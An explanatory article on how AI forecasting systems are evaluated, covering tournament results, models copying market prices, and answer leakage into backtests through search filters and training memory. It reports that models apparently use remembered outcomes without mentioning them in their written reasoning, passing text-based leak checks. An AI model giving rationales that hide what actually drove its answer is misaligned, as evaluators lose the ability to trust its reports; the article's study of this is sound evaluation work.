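Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes forecasting as a test of "real reasoning", and one of its comparisons partly supports this. In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model, but one had a higher setting for how much it reasoned before answering. The bot with the higher setting won in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average score relative to other bots rose from 4.56 to 11.3. Both versions had the same prompt and news service, so the gain probably came from how the model used the material it found. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the higher setting would win all eight only once in 256 times. However, the pairs all answered the same questions, so they weren't fully independent.

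This shows that more reasoning can make forecasts more accurate, but not which kind of reasoning helps. The order in which AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench offers some evidence about that. Systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and one first ranked above them on market questions at the end of June. The institute says dataset questions favour models because they require looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates, while market questions often need judgement about unusual events.

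A model could answer the question about riots in the Philippines from a base rate alone. It could download the past counts and check how often a 30-day total had exceeded the average for the year before it. If that had happened in 40 of the last 100 periods, the model could answer 40% without knowing anything about Philippine politics. The forecast would be sound but would provide little evidence that the model could explain why riots break out.

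Developers can also prepare for dataset questions because the templates and sources are public. Good Judgment describes the test as open-book for AI teams, whereas the superforecasters took it blind. It adds that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

FutureEval's results show hints of the same pattern. In spring the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into this, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones. Some bots also gained points on numerical questions without forecasting any better. If the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, they put all their probability on whole numbers, which people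 can't easily do with the site's controls. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

De Neufville argues that base rates are AI's main advantage over people. He used to think that judgement mattered more, but now suspects that people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A person could have done both, but de Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

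He is describing his own business partner's product, but his argument fits the results. A model that finds the right records and counts correctly is reasoning well about many questions in these tournaments. The scores are less informative about questions for which no such records exist.

### How much copying the market would earn

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes the market price, which is usually ten days old by the deadline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying was enough to make it the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

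Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied every price from the prompt would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026, where higher is better. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's best system scored 76.6.

A stricter version of the test compares each of 527 forecasters with the market on the questions it answered. It uses the market price on the day of the deadline, which is a little more accurate than the price in the prompt. Of the 527, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system (uncorrected p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (uncorrected p = 0.017) came close.

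Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This argument works for the superforecasters but is less convincing for Cassi's system, which got attention because it had outperformed hundreds of others on largely the same questions.

Seeing the price helps weaker systems a lot. The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus found that the median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Answering 50% to every question scores 50. These models had no search tools, but they would still have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged than by reasoning about it.

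Cassi's system also uses the price, but as a check. A version from early 2026 first made its own forecast. If that forecast was far from the price, a model reviewed it and could change it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, compared with a gap of 0.017 to the superforecasters.

Using a market price can still be sound. The superforecasters saw the same prices in 2024, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price also doesn't prove that a system copied it. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any two sensible forecasters will agree. Dominus claims only that forecasts resemble prices, since outside teams don't publish their prompts.

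When a system relies on the market price, though, a high score is little evidence for the rest of its rationale. Good Judgment describes a case from a Financial Times backtest that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market. It wrote in its rationale for the April 2026 decision that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which at least shows readers where its forecast came from.

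FutureEval keeps the professionals' forecasts secret so bots can't copy them, but a bot with web search might still find betting prices on similar questions. The most direct test of independent judgement would be to run the top systems with and without access to prices, as the institute does with its own models. Dominus notes that no such comparison exists for outside entries.

### Conditional forecasts and AI progress

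A rationale usually implies more forecasts than the one it accompanies. If a model says that the farmers' threat makes Norland's budget less likely to pass, it should give the budget a better chance if the farmers withdraw the threat. A question about what will happen if something else happens calls for a conditional forecast, and the answer can be calculated from two ordinary ones:

P(B if A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

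Suppose the model gives the budget an 80% chance of passing, the farmers a 40% chance of withdrawing, and a 34% chance that both happen. The budget then has an 85% chance of passing if the farmers withdraw (0.34 ÷ 0.40) and a 77% chance if they don't ((0.80 − 0.34) ÷ 0.60). Comparing these two numbers shows how much the model's budget forecast depends on whether the farmers withdraw, which the 80% forecast alone doesn't show.

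Models may be worse at conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, they had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones, as if the systems didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a better test. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the models it describes are now old. But if the weakness persists, it would suggest that systems can reach good probabilities without a good grasp of how one event affects another.

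The original ForecastBench can't settle the matter. Half of its first 1,000 questions were about pairs of events, but Karger and colleagues left those out of the sample given to people because expert forecasters are expensive.

Causal questions are harder still. Voters who are angry about a bad economy might elect the opposition, and the economy might then stay bad. In that case, the correct answer to "if the opposition wins, will the economy be bad?" is yes, even if the opposition does no harm. No tournament can directly score whether the opposition caused the bad economy, because history happens only once. Alexander says the institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, replay it many times and see what difference the change made.

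Forecasts about AI itself are another weak spot. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they put only a 5% chance on AI solving a Millennium Problem that year, but AI did solve one of these famous open problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar underestimate in 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%.

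Events with a 5% chance do happen. Alexander also notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. The errors are correlated, so a long list of them may amount to only a few independent errors. Even so, they have gone in the same direction for years, and forecasters had the chance to learn from them.

One possible explanation is that favouring the status quo, usually a good habit, works badly in a field that changes quickly. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits the tournament, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved no. Because the tournament covers many subjects, following the advice in a fast-changing field will barely lower a bot's overall score.

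### What tournaments do with rationales

Metaculus uses the same prompt to make its own bots write a rationale. Before giving a probability, each bot has to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. But when Metaculus (2026) announced the summer tournament, it made prizes conditional on a survey about how each bot works and did not list published rationales as a condition. Metaculus chooses its human professionals partly for their history of explaining forecasts clearly, but their tournament scores depend only on the forecasts.

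ForecastBench collected more material in 2024, when its superforecasters submitted rationales, search terms and the web addresses they found useful. The institute published these with rationales from models, but it doesn't grade the rationales for the leaderboard either. Outside the tournaments, Bright Line Watch lets readers search the rationales of systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch and filter the questions by whether they have resolved.

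Grading the winners' rationales would be awkward in any case, because many of the most accurate forecasts are averages. Metaculus's bots forecast each question five times and submit a combination of the results. The xAI entry that tied for second place on ForecastBench in early 2026 averaged eight forecasts. On the Norland question, one run might give 75% with the rationale that the farmers are serious, and another might give 85% with the rationale that they are bluffing. Neither rationale explains the average of 80%.

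## Backtests and the ways answers leak into them

Someone who changes a bot's prompt in May may not learn from a live tournament until August whether the change helped. According to FutureSearch, this wait leads teams to release whatever looked good in development and rely on the leaderboard to show whether it works. A backtest can give them a score the same day.

Backtests are also repeatable. The web changes, so nobody can rerun last month's live forecast under the same conditions. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave two versions of Google's Gemini the same research summaries for 1,417 resolved questions. The newer version had a Brier score of 0.129 and the older one 0.138, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce. They also ran one Claude model eight times on each of 200 hard questions. On 38% of them, the eight forecasts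 fell on both sides of 50%, even though the same sources were available every time.

None of this is worth much if the model already has the answers, because its rationale then only justifies a known result.

### How the future gets in

Answers leak into a backtest most directly through the model's memory of its training data. Testers try to prevent this by using only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only the main training data and leave out user feedback that the company collected afterwards. In one of their examples, GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and reported no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When a prompt stated that its cutoff was November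 2023, it gave the date of their meeting that month. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had reported in October that the meeting was planned.

Paleka and colleagues note that a model's release date is a firmer limit on what it could have learned than its stated cutoff, and that a buffer of a few months after the cutoff may be enough in practice. Another check is to ask the questions without search tools. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) did this with questions dated 1 July 2026. The best model scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% earns 50, so the models can't have remembered many of the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, after confirming that it leaked answers to questions from late 2025.

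*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a scan of traces for events the model could not have known about, but cautions that a clean trace doesn't rule out leakage from memory. A model might forecast 90% instead of 70% because of something in its training data, without this showing in the trace. Checking the dates of facts in a rationale has the same limit.

Searches can also leak answers, even when the search engine is told to return only pages from before the cutoff date, because pages often change after publication. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question, with a cutoff date in November 2021, about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. One search result was a database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until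 2023. Live data causes similar leaks. When the developers of the *AIA Forecaster* asked a search service about a company's shares with a cutoff date in July 2024, it returned the price from July 2025.

A web page can also leak later information when the article on it hasn't changed. The missile search returned a 2016 article that contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

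A page's stated date isn't always reliable either. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text included Finland joining NATO in 2023.

Sometimes a page reveals the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the date filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one.

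Search rankings are harder to clean, because every page in the results may be old. Google ranks old pages with its current algorithm, which may reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. That date had no strong link to the Electoral College until a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused these rankings. If later events did cause them, checking each page's text would not remove the hint.

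Finally, the choice of questions can give away answers even to a model with no search tools and no memory of the events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and already has the answer. It must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. Backtests that include only resolved questions can reveal answers in the same way. In 2025, the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" could only have resolved to no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another dataset. Testers can prevent this leak by including a question only if they could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.

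Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in advance, so the wording suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

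How testers choose questions can also inflate models' scores. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark called Hindcast, which keeps only those prediction markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A model that always followed Reddit would do very well on this benchmark but badly on the excluded questions where Reddit was wrong.

### An audit of date-filtered search

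Researchers still use date filters despite these problems. *TimeSeek* (2026), for example, tested ten models on 150 prediction markets and relied on date-filtered search to keep out later information.

To measure how often such filters fail, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and had a model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google with a filter for pages from before the day the question opened, and got 38,879 pages, or about 100 per question. DuckDuckGo returned 34,454 pages for 389 of the questions.

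They then used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an LLM judge, a language model that grades text against written criteria. The judge received each page with the question, the correct answer and the cutoff date, and scored the page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Highest-scoring page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
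|---|---|---|
| 1 or more: on topic but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more: a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more: strong evidence, or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4: reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained some information from after the cutoff date. The share was higher for older questions, whose pages had had longer to change. On Google, it was 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 and 27% for those from 2025.

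However, a forecaster doesn't read all 100 pages, and most pages don't leak anything important. Among 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, an average of 4.8 pages per question scored 3 or 4. If five pages in 100 leak, a model that opens ten at random will find at least one of them about 42% of the time. But models don't open pages at random, and a page that discusses the outcome may well look the most relevant.

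The judge was fairly reliable. Two people graded 134 pages, and their scores matched the judge's on 76.1% of them (counting 0 and 1 as the same). Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.85. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The real agreement may be a little lower, because El Lahib and colleagues also used these pages to check the judge's prompt while refining it.

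Even rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the 41% figure, since one leaking page in 100 is enough for a question to count. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one clean page in 500, about 18% of questions with no leak would appear to have one. The judge may also have missed some leaks, because El Lahib and colleagues shortened the longest pages before the judge graded them.

They next tested how much leaks improve forecasts. They gave gpt-oss-120b the 93 questions and varied only the pages it received. The questions were all yes-or-no and opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

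| Pages provided | Average number per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Dozens of clean pages improved the model's score by only 0.002, leaving it barely better than always answering 50%. An average of fewer than five leaking pages lowered the score to 0.108 (lower is better). The model did slightly worse when it had only the pages that revealed the answer, and El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the other pages helped by corroborating them.

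Leaks would improve scores less in an ordinary backtest than they did here. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because each had a page that gave the answer away, and they gave the model only the leaking pages, with no clean ones to distract it. If 41% of the questions in a backtest got the full improvement of 0.134 and the rest got none, the overall score would improve by about 0.055. This rough estimate is nearly three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

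The audit has other limits. It used the same model as judge and forecaster, so both may have misread the same pages in the same way. It covers only two search engines and one forecasting platform, and it doesn't test any remedies.

### Saved pages and rebuilt webs

The surest way to stop pages from changing is to save copies of them. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) has 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of pages saved when the question was created, and models can search only these copies. The second edition, by Liptay and colleagues, has 1,417 questions from October 2025 with about 10,100 pages each, and FutureSearch has since released a third with 2,386 questions.

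Even with saved pages, later events can affect the order of search results, because the benchmark's search tool sends each query to Google as it is today and then drops any result outside the collection. Models also can't follow a lead to a page that nobody saved. The collections go out of date as new models train on later data. Most leading models now have training cutoffs later than the first edition's questions, which date from early 2025. Replacing a collection takes planning, because the pages have to be saved before the outcomes are known.

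*FutureSim* (2026) replays news articles day by day and lets models revise their forecasts on 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. Models can read only articles dated on or before the simulated day.

A different approach is to search the live web and remove whatever is too new. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, put a language model between the forecaster and its search tools. This filter receives the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer, and blocks any search result or page that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff. On 61 resolved questions, it lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. When GPT-5.4 forecast Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026 without the filter, it gave the correct answer, $249.41, in all three attempts. With the filter,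 its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40.

Some leaks still get through. When the researchers checked samples of 150 search outputs and 150 page visits, the filter had caught 24 of 26 leaks in the search outputs and all 41 in the pages. On a question about which film would top a box office chart in March 2026, the filter let through a result that named the winner, *Hoppers*, under a false date of April 2019. If 2 in 150 search outputs contain a missed leak, leaks are spread evenly, and a model makes 20 searches per question, at least one leak will reach it on about 24% of questions.

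The filter also removes legitimate evidence, including 14 of the 55 pages it blocked in the sample. Two days before the Oscar nominations, *Variety* predicted that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. The filter blocked the article because the prediction strongly implied the correct answer, although any forecaster could have read the article at the time. A filter that has the answer is more likely to remove correct predictions than wrong ones, so the remaining evidence may favor the wrong answer.

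Paleka and colleagues point out that filters can also make a model look better. Suppose a newspaper wrote in early December that Norland's budget would fail, then updated the article when the budget passed. A filter would remove the whole page, so the model would not be exposed to the misleading prediction that forecasters had to deal with at the time.

Chai, Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered scores and live scores from a contest called FutureX. This is encouraging, but the 11 data points come from only five methods and one week of the contest.

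Wang and colleagues use a filter that is given neither the question nor the answer. It checks only whether a page's text was public before the cutoff date, and it withholds the page if the timing is unclear. They combine the pages that pass with an archive of 20.1 million news pages, all captured before the cutoff date. A word-matching formula ranks the archive using only data from before that date, so later events can't affect the order.

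The archive can't leak, so it helps show how much leaks from the live web could matter. With both the archive and the live web, eight models scored an average of 3.4 points higher on the Brier Index than they did without any research. The archive alone accounted for about four-fifths of that gain, so leaks could explain roughly a fifth at most, and some of that fifth probably came from legitimate pages that the archive lacked. Some problems remain, because today's search engine still ranks the live results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some of the questions with the outcomes visible.

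### The AIA Forecaster's claim of parity

In November 2025, a team at the investment firm Bridgewater reported that its *AIA Forecaster* had matched the superforecasters. Eight months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that other systems had done the same in live tests. On 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters had 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, while the system made its forecasts afterwards, with a search tool that was supposed to exclude everything after 21 July 2024.

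The system runs ten forecasts per question and has a supervisor model look up facts to resolve their disagreements. A formula then moves the result away from 50% by raising its odds to the power of √3, which would turn 80% into about 92%. Without this step, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Its developers say that the system still beats the superforecasters if both sets of forecasts are adjusted this way.

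The developers blocked pages that often leaked answers, such as weather records, share-price charts and Wikipedia articles on chess players. An LLM judge then read 4,411 search responses and flagged 236. The developers checked 502 responses by hand and found leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged responses and 9 of the 421 others. From this they estimated that 1.65% of all search results leaked answers.

That estimate is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the judge seemed better at catching leaks in the sample than it was overall. If 9 in 421 unflagged responses leak, the 4,175 unflagged responses in the full set contain about 89 leaks. With about 47 more from the flagged responses, the total is about 136, or 3% of all responses. The share of questions with a leak could be much higher, because each question involves several searches.

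The developers saw this happen when they tried other models on a second benchmark of 1,610 prediction-market questions. The model gpt-oss-120b scored best and beat the market prices, but 17% of its queries had returned leaks, affecting 57% of the questions. The developers called the result "a mirage" and used a different model.

They also tested whether leaks had affected the main result. Removing everything the judge flagged changed the Brier score of a simpler version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. These effects are small, but the tests can't correct for leaks the judge missed, which were about two-thirds of all leaks by the corrected estimate.

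Even so, leaks may not account for much of the system's success. Suppose they affected 5% of the questions and improved the score on each by 0.134, as in El Lahib and colleagues' test. Without the leaks, the system would score about 0.114, a little worse than the superforecasters' 0.111 but far better than the general public's 0.145.

The developers also ran a live test in August 2025, which ruled out leaks. On the 64 prediction markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few questions. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always saying 50%, so its live performance depended on the information it found. No superforecasters took part, and every market closed within 11 days of the start. The live test is therefore evidence of the system's skill at short-range forecasting,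 but the claim that it matches superforecasters still rests on the backtest.

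## Finding leaked facts inside a rationale

Saved pages and filters control what a model reads, but the model can still bring in later facts from memory. When it states those facts in its rationale, Zhang and colleagues can find them by dating each claim. They also estimate how much of the forecast depended on the leaked claims.

### From single claims to a leakage rate

Suppose a backtest of the Norland question has a cutoff date of 1 December, and the rationale reads, "The budget committee approved the text on 9 December. The governing parties hold a majority of seats. Parliament has no recess before the deadline. My forecast is 95%."

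The first step is to split this rationale into factual claims that can each be checked separately, leaving out opinions and predictions. It contains three such claims.

The second step is to find the earliest date on which the public could have known each claim. That date may differ from any date in the claim. For example, "Kevin Durant averaged 26 points a game in 2018–19" dates from April 2019, when the season's statistics became final. A language model classifies the easiest claims by type. It always counts the outcome and its consequences as leaks, and never definitions or stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices. These types cover 30% to 50% of claims. For the rest, the model judges whether the date given in the rationale is plausible, and a search follows if it isn't.

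The third step is to estimate each claim's influence. Zhang and colleagues ask the forecasting model the question again with different subsets of the claims. The Norland results might look like this:

| Claims provided | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Committee approval | 80% |
| Majority | 65% |
| No recess | 50% |
| Committee approval, majority | 90% |
| Committee approval, no recess | 85% |
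| Majority, no recess | 70% |
| All three | 95% |

A claim's influence is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It is the average change in the forecast when the claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of claims, v is the forecast from a given set of claims, and the sum runs over every subset S of the claims other than i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the claims in which exactly the claims in S come before claim i.

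In the Norland case, the committee's approval raises the forecast by 35 points if it comes before the majority and by 25 points if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the approval's Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the majority and 0.05 for the recess. The three values add up to 0.50, the difference between the forecasts with no claims and with all three.

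The last step is to divide the influence of the leaked claims by the influence of all claims, ignoring plus and minus signs. Only the committee's approval is leaked, so the weighted leakage rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%. Counting the claims without weighting them would give one in three, or 33%.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra claim, so eight claims require 256 forecasts. For longer rationales, Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

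### Leakage with and without search

They applied the method to 2,769 yes-or-no questions and three models: Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the questions, 1,942 had resolved before all three models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models might have remembered the answers. The other 827 resolved after the cutoffs and served as a control group.

Qwen3.5 had a weighted leakage rate of 5.2% when its only safeguard was an instruction to use nothing from after the cutoff date. Adding date-filtered search raised the rate to 13.1%. The TimeSPEC system, which searches the same way but then checks each claim, cut the rate to 1.8% but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

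In the control group, date-filtered search produced leakage rates of 16.7% to 18.5%, depending on the model. If the stated knowledge cutoffs are right, none of this leakage came from remembered outcomes. Most of it probably came through the search filter, which is consistent with the audit by El Lahib and colleagues. Some may be measurement error, since even TimeSPEC had rates of 2.7% to 4.2% on these questions. Those rates could reflect leaks it missed or clean claims with wrong dates.

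### TimeSPEC on stocks, salaries and court cases

TimeSPEC first searches for pages from before the cutoff date and drafts a forecast with a rationale. A checker then dates each claim, searching further if the date is uncertain. If it finds a leak, the model writes a new rationale without the leaked claims, which the checker also reviews. Finally, a model makes a forecast under instructions to use only the approved claims.

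Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 on three tasks where they expected leaks to matter to different degrees. The model ranked groups of five stocks by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It also estimated the annual pay in 137 basketball contracts and predicted the results of 100 US Supreme Court cases after oral argument. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, with the weighted leakage rate in brackets. Ranking the stocks at random would score 0.5 on average.

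| Method | Stocks | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.815 (11.7%) |
| Claim check without search | 0.602 (10.2%) | 0.555 (11.3%) | 0.813 (5.6%) |
| Date-filtered search | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) |
| TimeSPEC | 0.613 (12.2%) | 0.695 (12.8%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

On the stock task, removing leaked claims lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.602 even without search. This is good evidence that the claims affected the rankings rather than just appearing in the rationales. On the court cases, leaks made almost no difference, probably because precedents and argument transcripts were already public.

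The most influential claims were often leaks. With the instruction alone, the most influential claim in a salary rationale was a leak 70.8% of the time, compared with an average of 48.2% for the top five.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in scores between date-filtered search and TimeSPEC to leaks. The gap is 0.194 for salaries, 0.111 for stocks and 0.017 for court cases. But TimeSPEC can also do worse because it lacks legitimate evidence. In 2019, Kevin Durant signed a contract worth $41.06 million a year, one week after the cutoff date for the question about his salary. The other methods all estimated about $41 million, and their rationales cited the deal. TimeSPEC estimated $29.5 million, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an honest error. Yet the instruction-only rationale also cited the league's maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience, about $39.9 million, which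 they count as valid evidence from before the cutoff date. A forecaster who used that figure would have been within 3% of the right answer.

### Errors in dating claims

The method depends on getting the dates right. One question was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a cutoff date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5's rationale mentioned a settlement with the regulator and dated it to late August. The check found the correct date, 29 September, and marked the claims about the settlement as leaks.

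But the same check labelled Musk's tweet and the start of the investigation as timeless definitions, a type it passes without a search. The mistake did no harm here because both happened in August, but a later event with the same label would also have passed.

A wrong date can also pass because it looks plausible. In the Durant example, the check without search accepted a claim that reports in "late June" had announced his contract. The announcement came on 30 June, a week after the cutoff date of 23 June.

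Strict checks have the opposite problem of rejecting information that was not leaked. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used one model to filter search results and another to review its decisions. The filter removed 320 of the 341 results that the second model judged to be leaks, but also 577 of the 1,931 it judged clean. One of these was a page about the usual weather in Dijon, which the filter rejected because it mentioned June 2025. Zhang and colleagues' rule for vague dates can cause similar errors. It treats "2023" as 31 December 2023, so in a test with a cutoff date in November 2023 it could reject a fact that had been public since January.

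### When the model remembers but doesn't say so

Even if every claim in a rationale were dated correctly, a leakage check would cover only what the model wrote. In one stock-ranking example, TimeSPEC had a leakage rate of 0% and still ranked Moderna first out of five healthcare companies, citing the share price's recovery in 2019. Moderna did have the best return of the five, because of its COVID-19 vaccine. The ranking could be luck, since a random one would put Moderna first one time in five, or the stated reason may be the real one. But a model that remembered the vaccine could also have chosen Moderna and then found a reason from 2019. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC's final instruction to use only approved claims doesn't erase the model's memory.

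The influence calculation has the same gap. The prompts for the subset forecasts contain the question and the claims but no cutoff date. Suppose a model remembers that Norland's budget passed. It might forecast 94% with no claims, and 95% after reading that the government has a majority and that there is no recess. The two claims have a combined influence of 0.01 and neither is a leak, so the leakage rate is 0%, even though nearly the whole forecast came from memory. A model can therefore show low measured leakage and high accuracy on old questions either by forecasting well or by silently recalling the outcomes.

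The subset forecasts measure how the model responds to a list of claims in a new, short prompt. This may differ from how those claims affected the original forecast, which the model made with different instructions and possibly pages of search results. If the model chose its number first and added a convincing claim afterwards, that claim could still get a high Shapley value.

Other checks that rely on the text have the same weakness. *AIA Forecaster* describes a prompt that has an LLM judge search very confident, correct forecasts for mentions of the outcome and for future events described in the past tense. A forecasting model that avoids both would pass.

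There is good evidence that models use leaked facts without mentioning them in their reasoning. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They used 201 questions that resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 that resolved after all of the cutoffs. The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, an LLM judge found no information from 2023 or later in about 98% of the traces for the older questions. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 94% of a sample of 36. Models trained specifically to reason had slightly cleaner traces than the others, but a larger gap in Brier score (0.097 against 0.067).

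Older questions might be easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that year, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), which has a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse than GPT-5.1. DeepSeek may have remembered the outcomes of the late-2024 questions, or only news from that autumn that made them easier to predict. Both count as leakage in a test with a cutoff date in January 2023.

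### Looking for leaks in the scores

Zhang and Stadie, two of the researchers behind the claim-level method, have since tried to detect leakage without using rationales. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) first shows that a better score before a model's knowledge cutoff than after it is weak evidence of leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have remembered any outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. A model's knowledge of the world gradually goes out of date after its cutoff, which makes later questions harder.

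Memory of outcomes, by contrast, should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in error there, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. To test this, they trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same invented news reports, except that only one copy's reports included the outcomes. Seeing one report with the outcome improved the Brier score on a question by about 0.01, and seeing 64 improved it by 0.063. Error jumped at the cutoff by 0.052 for the copy with leaks and by 0.012 for the other. The method detected the leaks but overstated their effect, since the true average improvement was 0.024.

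Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. If memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, it multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give Norland's budget a 60% chance of passing, for a score of 0.16. A memory that the budget passed, with w = 0.5, would move the forecast to 80% and the score to 0.04. That is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring, and readers would not find a forecast of 80% suspicious.

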